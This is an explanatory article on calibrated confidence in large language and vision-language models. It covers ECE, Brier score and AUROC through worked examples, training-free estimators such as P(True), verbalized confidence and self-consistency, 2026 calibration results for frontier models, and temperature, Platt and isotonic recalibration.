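# Fine-tuning for calibration versus training-free confidence estimation in large language and vision-language models

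## What is calibrated confidence, and how is it measured?

A large language model is a neural network that answers questions by generating text, and a vision-language model does the same with an image as part of its input. Both make mistakes that usually read as fluently as their correct answers. Confidence estimation tries to assign each answer a number between 0 and 1 that gives the probability that the answer is correct. Researchers either fine-tune the model on a record of its own right and wrong answers so that its confidence matches its accuracy, or leave its weights unchanged and compute the number from its outputs or internal activations.

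If a model's estimated probability of being correct is trustworthy, a hospital or law firm can have a person check only the doubtful outputs. A system can also use this probability to decide when to decline to answer, run a verification step or pass the question to a stronger model, as Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026) note in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*.

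Model developers rarely publish calibration results. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely confidence matches the observed share of correct answers. For example, 80% of the answers given a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. Discrimination is how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones.

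An estimator can have either property without the other. Suppose ten answers all get a confidence of 0.7, and seven of them are right. The confidence is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help identify the three wrong answers. In the measures defined below, the expected calibration error is 0, the best possible value, and the AUROC is 0.5, which is chance level. If the seven correct answers instead get 0.2 and the three wrong ones 0.1, the ranking is perfect (AUROC 1), but the confidences are far below the 70% accuracy.

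Which property matters more depends on the use. A reviewer with time to check 50 answers out of 1,000 needs only a good ranking, to pick out the 50 with the lowest confidence. A rule based on costs also requires the confidence values themselves to be accurate. If an undetected error costs $100 and a check that catches it costs $5, checking saves money on average whenever the chance of an error is above 5%, so a person should check every answer with a confidence below 0.95. That threshold makes sense only if answers marked 0.95 are right 95% of the time.

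### Three measures, worked on ten answers

All three standard measures use a confidence $c_i$ and an outcome $y_i$ for each answer $i$, where $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. Here are ten invented answers, grouped by confidence. Seven are correct, as before.

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
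| 0.6 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.04 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.58 |

Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts the $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

With one bin per row, that gives 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.12. (The result depends on how one draws the bins and how many answers fall into them.)

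The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

A correct answer with confidence 0.6 contributes 0.4² = 0.16, and a wrong one with the same confidence contributes 0.6² = 0.36. The ten squared errors add up to 1.66, so their mean, the Brier score, is 0.166. Lower is better for both the Brier score and ECE.

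AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly drawn correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one. Ties count half, as in the formula that *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) gives:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(C^{+} > C^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(C^{+} = C^{-})$$

Here $C^{+}$ is the confidence of the correct answer and $C^{-}$ that of the incorrect one. Seven correct and three incorrect answers make 21 pairs. The four correct answers at 0.9 rank above all three incorrect ones, for 12 points. Each of the two correct answers at 0.6 ties with two incorrect ones and ranks above the third, for 2 points each. The correct answer at 0.3 ties with one incorrect answer and ranks below the other two, which adds half a point. The total is 16.5 out of 21, or 0.79. AUROC depends only on the order of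 the confidences, so halving every confidence in the table leaves it at 0.79, while ECE rises from 0.12 to 0.37.

This estimator has a worse ECE than the one that gave every answer 0.7 (0.12 against 0), but a better Brier score (0.166 against 0.21) and a better AUROC (0.79 against 0.5). Anyone deciding which answers to check would prefer this estimator.

### What the Brier score adds together

The Brier score can rank the two estimators sensibly because it reflects calibration and discrimination at once. Murphy showed in 1973, for weather forecasts, that it splits into three parts. Write $a(c)$ for the share of correct answers among those with confidence $c$, and $\bar{y}$ for the overall accuracy. Then

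$$\mathrm{Brier} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(c - a(c))^2\bigr]}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(a(c) - \bar{y})^2\bigr]}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

*An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (Hebling Vieira, 2026) gives a short derivation. Within a group of answers that share a confidence $c$, the mean squared error is the variance of the outcomes, $a(c)(1-a(c))$, plus the squared distance between $c$ and the group's accuracy, $a(c)$. Averaged over all groups, the squared distance is the reliability term. The average variance within groups is the total variance, $\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$, minus the resolution, which is the variance between groups.

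Despite its name, the reliability term measures error, so it should be small. Resolution grows as the groups differ more in accuracy, and should be large. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right. For the ten answers in the table, reliability is 0.016, resolution is 0.060 and uncertainty is 0.21, which gives 0.016 − 0.060 + 0.21 = 0.166. A constant confidence of 0.7 has zero reliability error and zero resolution, leaving only the uncertainty of 0.21.

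Relabelling the confidence values, so that every 0.9 becomes 1.0 and every 0.6 or 0.3 becomes 0.5, would reduce the reliability term to zero and lower the table's Brier score to 0.150. Relabelling cannot raise resolution, because it gives answers with the same original value the same new value. Separating those answers requires more information about each one.

Poor reliability can also outweigh resolution. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, constructed a forecaster that faces six equally likely situations, with true probabilities of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.55. It forecasts the true probability in the first five and 1 in the last. Its reliability error of 0.034 exceeds its resolution of 0.029, so always forecasting the average probability would score better.

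ECE and the Brier score also conflict in real models. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compares the confidence that a model states in words with the agreement among ten sampled answers. It tested five Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right. Stated confidence had the lower ECE, 0.033 against 0.068, but agreement had twice the resolution, 0.064 against 0.032, and the better Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171. Stated confidence did well on ECE by staying near the overall accuracy, much like the constant 0.7. The ratio between the resolutions may well differ in larger models, but a low ECE reported alone is weak evidence that an estimator is good.

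The Brier score also has a weakness, which comes from its uncertainty term. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, warns against comparing scores between datasets where the event has different frequencies. A model that always gives its overall accuracy as its confidence scores 0.25 when half its answers are right and 0.09 when 90% are. Zero is not a realistic target either, because a forecaster who knows every true probability exactly still scores about 0.167 if those probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The dependence on accuracy also complicates comparisons with retrained models, since retraining may change the answers as well as the confidence. If accuracy rises, the Brier score can fall with no improvement in how well confidence tracks correctness.

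### Why the Brier score is a proper scoring rule

A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a stated probability once the outcome is known. It is proper if stating the true probability gives the lowest expected penalty, and strictly proper if every other value does worse. The proof for the Brier score takes two lines. Let the true probability of a correct answer be $p$ and the stated confidence $c$. With probability $p$ the penalty is $(1-c)^2$, and otherwise it is $c^2$, so the expected penalty is

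$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = c^2 - 2pc + p = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term does not depend on $c$, and the squared term reaches its minimum, zero, only when $c = p$. For an answer with a true probability of 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.21 at a confidence of 0.7 and 0.25 at a confidence of 0.9.

Other penalties that look just as reasonable fail this test, including the absolute difference between confidence and outcome. With that penalty, stating 0.7 for the same answer gives an expected penalty of 0.42, while stating 1 gives only 0.30. Training on it would push confidence to the extremes and produce overconfidence. ECE is also an unsafe training target because, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, a model can drive it towards zero by predicting its overall accuracy for every answer.

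Like the Brier score, the logarithmic score is strictly proper. It is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proved that the split into reliability, resolution and uncertainty extends to every strictly proper score.

### What a method can read or change inside a model

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the token probability is the value for the token it outputs. Multiplying the token probabilities in an answer gives the probability of that exact wording, which may be low for a correct answer that has many equally good phrasings.

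A hidden state is the list of numbers that a layer of the model computes at a given token and passes to the next layer. A final transformation turns the last layer's hidden state into the token probabilities, as Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models*.

A LoRA adapter is a small set of extra weights that adds the product of two thin matrices to some of a model's large weight matrices. Training adjusts only the thin matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 adapter has about 66,000 weights to train, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. An operator can switch off the adapter to restore the original model.

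A graded example consists of a question, the model's answer and a label for whether the answer was correct. The label may come from exact matching with a reference answer, a program's tests, a person or another language model. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) used a strong language model to grade free-form answers.

### Three classes of method

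Some estimators fit no parameters and instead prompt the model for a confidence score, read its token probabilities, or sample several answers and count how many agree. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), for instance, includes a baseline whose confidence is the share of ten sampled responses that match the answer being scored.

Other methods keep the model's weights fixed and fit a small additional component. This component can be a recalibration map, a function with few parameters that converts raw scores into better-calibrated ones. The best-known example is temperature scaling, which has a single parameter. The component can also be a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's hidden states whether the answer is correct. *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026) trains such a probe on a frozen vision-language model.

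Calibration-tuning changes the model's weights, either directly or through an adapter. Using a LoRA adapter counts as calibration-tuning even if the operator switches it on only to compute the confidence, after the original model has answered. Kapoor and colleagues compared LoRA adapters with a probe, which leaves the weights fixed, on the same graded examples, making the effect of changing the weights easy to see.

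Researchers disagree on what to call these classes. Seifi and colleagues use "training-free" only for methods that need neither training nor paired data, and count probes as training-based. Lin, Haghighat and colleagues (2025), in *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models*, use it for a method that fits a projection and one Gaussian distribution per class to labelled images, because the network stays frozen. Shorinwa and colleagues also allow training-free methods to use auxiliary models and additional data.

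Under the wide usage, a method can be called "training-free" and still need many labelled examples. Lin and colleagues report good results with as few as ten labelled images per class, which comes to 10,000 images for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Kapoor and colleagues needed about a thousand graded examples for fine-tuning to beat their baselines. The tasks and kinds of label differ, but the "training-free" method needs more labelled data than fine-tuning does here.

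Even under the narrow usage of "training-free", a method can easily stop qualifying. Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, but it is not a probability of being correct. Seifi and colleagues therefore fitted a map from scores to error probabilities, on up to 60 items from each benchmark, before they computed ECE. The resulting probabilities are not training-free, although the entropy is.

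From here on, "training-free" describes estimators that fit no parameters. "Frozen-weight" describes any estimator that leaves the model's weights unchanged, even if it also fits a map or a probe.

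## What can be read from a model without training anything?

An image classifier computes a probability for each class, and that probability can serve as its confidence. A language model computes no such number for a free-text answer. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give three reasons in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*. Many strings can express the same answer, there are far too many possible strings to add up the probability of all the correct ones, and both fine-tuning on human preferences and the settings for picking tokens distort the token probabilities. Training-free estimators work around these obstacles in different ways, and they can produce very different confidence values for the same answer.

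Suppose someone asks a model which city was Australia's seat of government in 1920, and it answers "It was Melbourne". That is correct, because the parliament moved to Canberra only in 1927. With the invented numbers used below, six estimators give this answer the following confidences:

| Estimator | What it uses | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Length-normalized sequence probability | Token probabilities of the answer | 0.71 |
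| P(True) | Probabilities of "True" and "False" after a second prompt | 0.80 |
| Verbalized confidence | A number the model writes | 0.95 |
| Self-consistency, exact match | Ten sampled answers | 0.30 |
| Semantic clustering | The same ten answers, grouped by meaning | 0.70 |
| Prompt ensemble | One answer to each of five paraphrases | 0.60 |

### Sequence probability

The simplest estimator reuses the token probabilities that the model computed while writing. Their product shrinks with every additional token, so researchers usually take the geometric mean, where $x$ is the question and $s_i$ is the $i$-th of $n$ tokens in the answer:

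$$c_{\text{seq}} = \Bigl(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})\Bigr)^{1/n}$$

If "It" has a probability of 0.5, "was" 0.9 and "Melbourne" 0.8, the product is 0.36 and its cube root is 0.71.

The value for "It" is low because the model could just as well have started with "Melbourne" or "The", which take up much of the remaining probability, and not because of anything to do with Australian history. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) reports a real case in which the opening word "At" had a probability of only 0.252, and calls such variation benign. Kapoor and colleagues compare the problem to a multiple-choice test in which two options are synonyms. A sensible model would divide its probability between them, so each would look less likely than the idea they share.

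Length normalization only partly solves the problem of length, because it raises the score of answers padded with predictable words. If the model had written "It was Melbourne in the state of Victoria", with a probability of 0.9 for each of the five extra tokens, the geometric mean would rise from 0.71 to 0.82. The plain product, which penalizes longer answers, would fall from 0.36 to 0.21.

### P(True) and verbalized confidence

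P(True) requires a second prompt, which contains the question and the proposed answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. The estimator compares the probabilities of the two possible replies:

$$c_{\text{true}} = \frac{p(\text{True})}{p(\text{True}) + p(\text{False})}$$

If a model judging its own answer gives "True" a probability of 0.60 and "False" 0.15, with the rest spread over other tokens, the confidence is 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80. The wording of the answer matters less because the answer is part of the input and the output is a single token. But self-evaluation adds the uncertainty of the judgment to that of the answer, as *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) points out, and a model that learned a false fact in training is likely to confirm it.

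If a provider hides token probabilities, a user can sample the true-or-false judgment several times and count how many replies are "true". *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compares both methods on Llama 3.1 70B. The average confidence was almost the same, but AUROC was 0.68 with counting and 0.73 with token probabilities.

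Verbalized confidence is easier to obtain. The prompt asks for a percentage $v$ along with the answer, and the confidence is $c_{\text{verb}} = v/100$, so "Confidence: 95%" becomes 0.95. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) includes two more elaborate prompts. One asks for the two best guesses, each with a probability. The other asks for up to four candidates and a "None of the above" option, with probabilities that add up to 1.

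The main weakness of verbalized confidence is that the values bunch near the top of the scale, which leaves little to rank answers by. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B stated an average confidence of 95% on questions with one correct answer but got 48% of them right. Asking the model for several candidate answers lowered its average confidence to 82% but raised AUROC only from 0.58 to 0.61.

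The probability a model states may also differ from the one that governs its output. Hu and colleagues describe models that are told a coin lands heads 70% of the time. The models can repeat the figure, but their token probabilities for heads and tails don't match it. Asking a model for its confidence and sampling its answers can therefore give different results even when the model has all the relevant facts.

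### Agreement among samples and paraphrases

Self-consistency draws $N$ answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$ to the same question and counts how many match the answer $a$ that needs a score:

$$c_{\text{cons}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_j = a]$$

Suppose ten samples contain "Melbourne" four times, "It was Melbourne" three times, "Canberra" twice and "Sydney" once. With exact matching, the confidence in "It was Melbourne" is 0.30, because only three samples match it. Semantic clustering groups answers with the same meaning, usually by using a second model to compare them in pairs. Seven of the ten samples then agree, so the confidence rises to 0.70.

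The clusters also give semantic entropy, which measures how widely the meanings spread:

$$H = -\sum_m P(C_m)\ln P(C_m)$$

Semantic entropy is 0.80 for clusters with shares $P(C_m)$ of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. It is computed for the question as a whole, so the answers "Melbourne" and "Sydney" get the same value. Like token entropy, it is not a probability of being correct.

Ten samples give a rough estimate, with a standard error of 0.14 if the true share is 0.7. The result also depends on the sampling temperature $T$, which raises each token probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the three cities are single tokens with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1, lowering it to 0.5 changes them to about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. The expected confidence in Melbourne rises from 0.70 to 0.91, although the model itself has not changed. At a temperature of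 zero (greedy decoding), the model always picks the most probable token, so all samples are identical and, as Kapoor and colleagues note, every answer gets a confidence of 1.

Long outputs cause another problem, because two correct computer programs rarely match word for word. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead measured how many short runs of text the programs share. On the programming problems in LiveCodeBench, this measure ranked the answers of four models reasonably well, with AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.80, but it was poor as a probability, with ECEs of 0.26 to 0.39. Programs that do the same thing can look quite different, so textual similarity doesn't naturally translate into a probability of being correct.

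A prompt ensemble varies the question. It puts $K$ paraphrases $x_1, \dots, x_K$ to the model and counts the answers that have the same meaning as $a$:

$$c_{\text{ens}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a(x_k) \equiv a]$$

One can also average another estimator, such as P(True), over the paraphrases. Paraphrasing works even with greedy decoding, because the variation comes from the input. Suppose three of five paraphrases produce "Melbourne", while two that ask for the "capital" produce "Canberra". The confidence in "Melbourne" is 0.60, but it's unclear how much of the disagreement reflects missing knowledge, since the paraphrases arguably ask different questions. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, class SPUQ, a method that uses paraphrases and meaningless extra tokens, as a measure of uncertainty about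 the input. They do not list it among the methods that give a confidence for a particular answer.

None of these counting methods can detect an error that the model makes every time. If training firmly instilled the false claim that Canberra was already the seat of government in 1920, the model will probably produce it in all ten samples and under most paraphrases of the question.

### Questions with several correct answers

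Agreement can also fall because the model gives more than one correct answer. Wang and colleagues give the example of a request for an over-the-counter headache drug. Of 20 sampled answers, 6 are acetaminophen, 12 are ibuprofen and 2 are wrong. The model is right 90% of the time, but self-consistency gives acetaminophen a confidence of only 0.3.

To measure the effect, they built 12,000 factual questions with one, two, four or six correct answers. The questions share templates and differ in details such as the range of years, as in "name one person who received this award between these years". For Llama 3.1 70B, more correct answers meant higher accuracy and lower confidence (all values in percent):

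| Correct answers per question | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| Self-consistency | 51.3 | 48.9 | 40.2 | 35.9 |
| Sequence probability | 77.6 | 76.4 | 73.0 | 71.0 |
| P(True) | 79.2 | 79.0 | 76.8 | 75.4 |
| Verbalized confidence | 94.8 | 94.7 | 93.1 | 92.3 |

Self-consistency is close to accuracy when a question has one correct answer, but 26 points below it when there are six. P(True) falls much less, because it scores an answer that has already been given. Self-consistency fell by only 6 points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 15 for the 70-billion-parameter one, probably because the larger model can produce more of the correct answers and alternates among them.

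As a remedy, Wang and colleagues add up the sequence probabilities of all the sampled responses $S$:

$$c_{\text{sum}} = \sum_{s \in S} p(s \mid x)$$

On a mixture of all four kinds of question, the sum reached an AUROC of 0.767, a modest gain over 0.753 for self-consistency. But it gives every answer to a question the same score, so a model that splits its probability between Melbourne and Canberra would appear confident in both. The method relies on wrong answers having low probabilities, which seems to have held for these questions.

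### Do token probabilities predict correctness?

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, both with and without its multiple-choice options. When the models answered with a single letter, the probability of the top letter separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, and it did so better in more capable models. For open-ended answers, Kapoor and colleagues used perplexity, normally defined as the inverse of the length-normalized probability above. Perplexity generally failed to predict correctness, and it did no better in more capable models. The models tested are now old, but more knowledge alone wouldn't stop different phrasings of the same answer from competing for probability.

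Token probabilities are more likely to yield useful confidence estimates on mathematical problems, because the final answer is a number and the model writes out its reasoning first. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of word problems. An almost identical abstract appeared at ICML 2026 under the title *On Calibration of Modern Language Models*. They compared single-pass estimators, which reuse the probabilities from the original response, with multi-pass estimators, which run the model again.

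One of the multi-pass estimators was P(True). The other was Monte Carlo dropout, which sets a random selection of the network's internal values to zero and so produces slightly different token probabilities on each pass. Ma and colleagues kept the written response fixed, ran $T$ such passes and measured how much the resulting distributions $P_t$ disagreed at each token of the final answer:

$$D = H\Bigl(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} P_t\Bigr) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(P_t)$$

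Here $H$ is entropy. The confidence is $1 - D$, limited to the range from 0 to 1 and averaged over the tokens of the final answer. With two passes, the confidence for a token is 1 ($D = 0$) if both assign probability 1 to the same token, and 0.31 ($D = 0.69$) if they assign it to different tokens.

Averaged over the five models, their results give these ECEs:

| Estimator | GSM8K | SVAMP | GSMHard |
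|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response, geometric mean | 0.095 | 0.078 | 0.371 |
| Whole response, arithmetic mean | 0.094 | 0.068 | 0.418 |
| Final answer only, arithmetic mean | 0.158 | 0.135 | 0.494 |
| P(True) | 0.113 | 0.104 | 0.337 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.106 | 0.091 | 0.110 |
| *Accuracy, for comparison* | *0.829* | *0.858* | *0.488* |

The arithmetic mean of token probabilities had a lower ECE when taken over the whole response than over the final answer alone, in all 15 combinations of model and dataset. Once a model has written out its reasoning, it gives the final number a probability close to 1, even if the reasoning is wrong. The probabilities of the earlier tokens still reflect some of the uncertainty. Ma and colleagues show that the running average of token probabilities starts out the same for right and wrong responses and gradually diverges.

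Still, the low ECEs on the two easier datasets are due in large part to the models' high accuracy there. When an estimator is overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence equals accuracy plus ECE. For the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, that sum is 0.90 on GSM8K, 0.89 on SVAMP and 0.91 on GSMHard, although its accuracy ranges from 0.32 to 0.73. Its mean confidence apparently changed little with dataset difficulty, so its ECE was lower where its accuracy was higher.

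Monte Carlo dropout seems to avoid this problem, with an ECE near 0.1 on all three datasets. However, Ma and colleagues chose the dropout rate separately for each model and dataset, using 100 labelled examples, so the method isn't strictly training-free. On the GSM8K examples used for tuning, raising the rate from 0.10 to 0.20 increased Llama 3.1 8B's ECE from 0.16 to 0.58. Dropout also had a worse Brier score in 13 of the 15 combinations than a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy would have had.

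For P(True), adding the true-or-false question to the end of the original response, instead of sending everything again in a new prompt, kept ECE the same or improved it in 10 of the 15 combinations.

### How well frontier models' stated confidence matched their accuracy in 2026

Most providers of frontier models don't expose token probabilities, so the 2026 measurements of these models mainly concern verbalized confidence. The results range from very good to very poor, depending on the model and the task.

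ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. GPT-5 scored between 0.117 and 0.141, depending on its reasoning setting, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Guessing at random and always stating 25% would give 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than that.

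A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question had a Brier score of 0.105, almost level with the best models. But the volunteer got 70.5% of the questions right and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.7%, and higher accuracy alone lowers the Brier score. If each had given every answer a confidence equal to their own overall accuracy, the volunteer would have scored 0.208 and Gemini 0.143. The volunteer's confidence was therefore much more informative than Gemini's about which answers were right.

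Stated confidence has also improved relative to sampling, so the common assumption that sampling gives better confidence estimates no longer holds for every model. Zhang and colleagues compared stated confidence with the agreement among ten samples on five text benchmarks covering exam questions, reasoning, mathematics and code. For the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, sampling had the better AUROC on all five. Results for Gemini 3.5 Flash were mixed. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, stated confidence had the better AUROC and ECE on all five, with ECEs between 0.025 and 0.075.

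Two strong models can differ sharply in calibration on the same task. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked six models 41 questions about synthetic financial documents, three times each. With only the relevant documents available, GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 answers. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but 82.9% of the answers were right. Claude Fable 5 stated at least 90% confidence in 97 answers. Its confidence in those answers averaged 94.5%, and 94.8% of them were right. The automatic grader rejected some correct answers because of their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million", so the true gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence and accuracy is probably smaller.

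Calibration gaps are larger on harder problems. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.483 on logic problems for GPT-5.4, which stated its confidence before solving them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an ECE of 0.341 before solving and 0.472 afterwards, and its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695, so writing out a solution made its confidence less reliable. The same model had ECEs below 0.08 in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, so a model's calibration on one set of tasks and prompts is evidently a poor guide to its calibration on different ones.

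Some of the worst calibration figures come from questions selected for difficulty. Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 expert-level questions. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), human reviewers considered a question only after several models had failed to answer it correctly. Its calibration error is a root mean square, which gives large gaps between confidence and accuracy more weight than ECE does. In the February 2026 results for *Humanity's Last Exam*, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 45.9% of the questions right with a calibration error of 50%, Claude Opus 4.6 got 34.4% with 46%, and GPT-5 Pro got 31.6% with 49%. Selecting questions because models fail on them makes even a well-calibrated model look overconfident, at least if it fails on the same ones. Mistakes in the answer key have the same effect.

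Forecasting success is harder still on unsolved mathematical problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra pick open conjectures in geometry that it gave at least a 50% chance of resolving, before it attempted any of them. Selecting problems for high forecasts tends to select the model's overestimates. On the 87 valid problems, the average forecast was 61.7%, but the model resolved only nine (10.3%). The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time. The forecasts still ranked the problems better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.714. The 17 problems with forecasts of at least 75% included four of the nine successes, so a mathematician with limited time would have done well to start with those.

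## What do fitted corrections and probes add while the weights stay fixed?

GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's forecasts for open conjectures were much too high, but they ranked the problems better than chance. With a record of such forecasts and their outcomes, anyone could fit a function that lowers the forecasts without changing the model. Such a recalibration map helps when the ranking is good but the values are inaccurate. Improving the ranking requires more information about each answer, which can come from a second model or from the first model's hidden states.

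### Temperature, Platt and isotonic scaling

Before a model computes the probabilities of $K$ options, it computes a raw score for each one, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Temperature scaling first divides every logit $z_k$ by the same number $T$:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, which reduces overconfidence. The formula is the same as for the sampling temperature, but here it is applied after the model has answered. The option with the highest logit stays the most probable at every temperature, so the correction doesn't change the model's accuracy.

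Fitting $T$ means choosing the value that gives the lowest average logarithmic score on a set of questions with known answers, separate from the training data. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that this score is a convex function of $1/T$, with a single minimum as long as the model got at least one question wrong. If it got them all right, the score keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, and the fitted map would give every answer a confidence of 1. A model can easily get every question in a small calibration set right by luck, so Mattei and Loureiro suggest not letting $T$ go below 1.

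Suppose a model answers 200 yes-or-no questions. For 100 of them, the logit of the chosen answer is 4 higher than that of the other, and 88 of these answers are right. For the other 100, the gap is 2, and 73 are right. With two options, a gap of $g$ gives a confidence of $\sigma(g/T)$ at temperature $T$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$.

| | Share correct | $T=1$ | $T=2$ | $T=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
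| Confidence, gap of 4 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Confidence, gap of 2 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Average logarithmic score | | 0.583 | 0.475 | 0.494 |
| ECE | | 0.126 | 0.001 | 0.079 |
| AUROC | | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The best temperature is almost exactly 2. It nearly eliminates the calibration error, and AUROC stays at 0.62 throughout.

Platt scaling has two parameters. It converts a single score $z$ into

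$$c = \sigma(az + b)$$

The extra parameter $b$ matters when a model is wrong more often than right. Suppose P(True) is 0.80 (a logit of 1.39) for a group of answers, but only 40% of them are correct. Raising the temperature brings the confidence closer to 0.5 but never below it. Platt scaling with $a = 1$ and $b = -1.79$ lowers it to 0.40.

Isotonic regression assumes only that higher scores should not mean lower accuracy. It fits the non-decreasing step function $f$ that minimizes the squared error on the calibration set:

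$$\min_{f\ \text{non-decreasing}} \; \sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl(f(c_i) - y_i\bigr)^2$$

Isotonic regression merges neighbouring groups whose accuracies are in the wrong order. If equal numbers of answers score 0.7 and 0.8, with accuracies of 0.70 and 0.60 respectively, both groups get a confidence of 0.65. The method can fit any rising curve, but it relies on few examples at the ends of the scale. If all the top-scoring calibration answers happen to be correct, it gives new answers in that range a confidence of exactly 1.

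*Beyond ECE* (2026) measures the danger of confident errors by dividing each error by one minus the answer's confidence and averaging over all answers. The average should be close to 1 for a calibrated estimator, and it becomes very large if a wrong answer has confidence near 1. For classifiers based on decision trees, the average exceeded its expected value by more than one standard deviation on 11 of 15 datasets with isotonic regression, compared with 6 with the raw scores and 3 with Platt scaling.

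The three maps need slightly different labels. Temperature scaling over several answer options requires the correct option for each question. Platt scaling and isotonic regression need only graded examples, because they start from a single score. Free-text answers have no fixed list of options, so *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2025) includes a baseline that has the model judge its own answer and applies the temperature to the two possible replies. This baseline also needs only graded examples.

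Having few parameters helps when labels are scarce. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), which made temperature scaling popular, tested a 110-layer network that sorts images into 100 classes. With 5,000 held-out images, temperature scaling cut the network's ECE from 0.165 to 0.013, and isotonic regression cut it to 0.050. Matrix scaling, which multiplies the logits by a full matrix and so has 10,100 parameters here, raised ECE to 0.255.

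### Why a better scale leaves the ranking alone

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. A strictly increasing map $\varphi$ preserves that order, since $\varphi(a) > \varphi(b)$ exactly when $a > b$, so it cannot change AUROC. It can reduce ECE to zero if the share of correct answers rises strictly with confidence and $\varphi$ replaces each confidence with that share.

A reviewer with time for only 50 answers would therefore pick the same 50 as before, but a cost-based threshold such as 0.95 would now work as intended.

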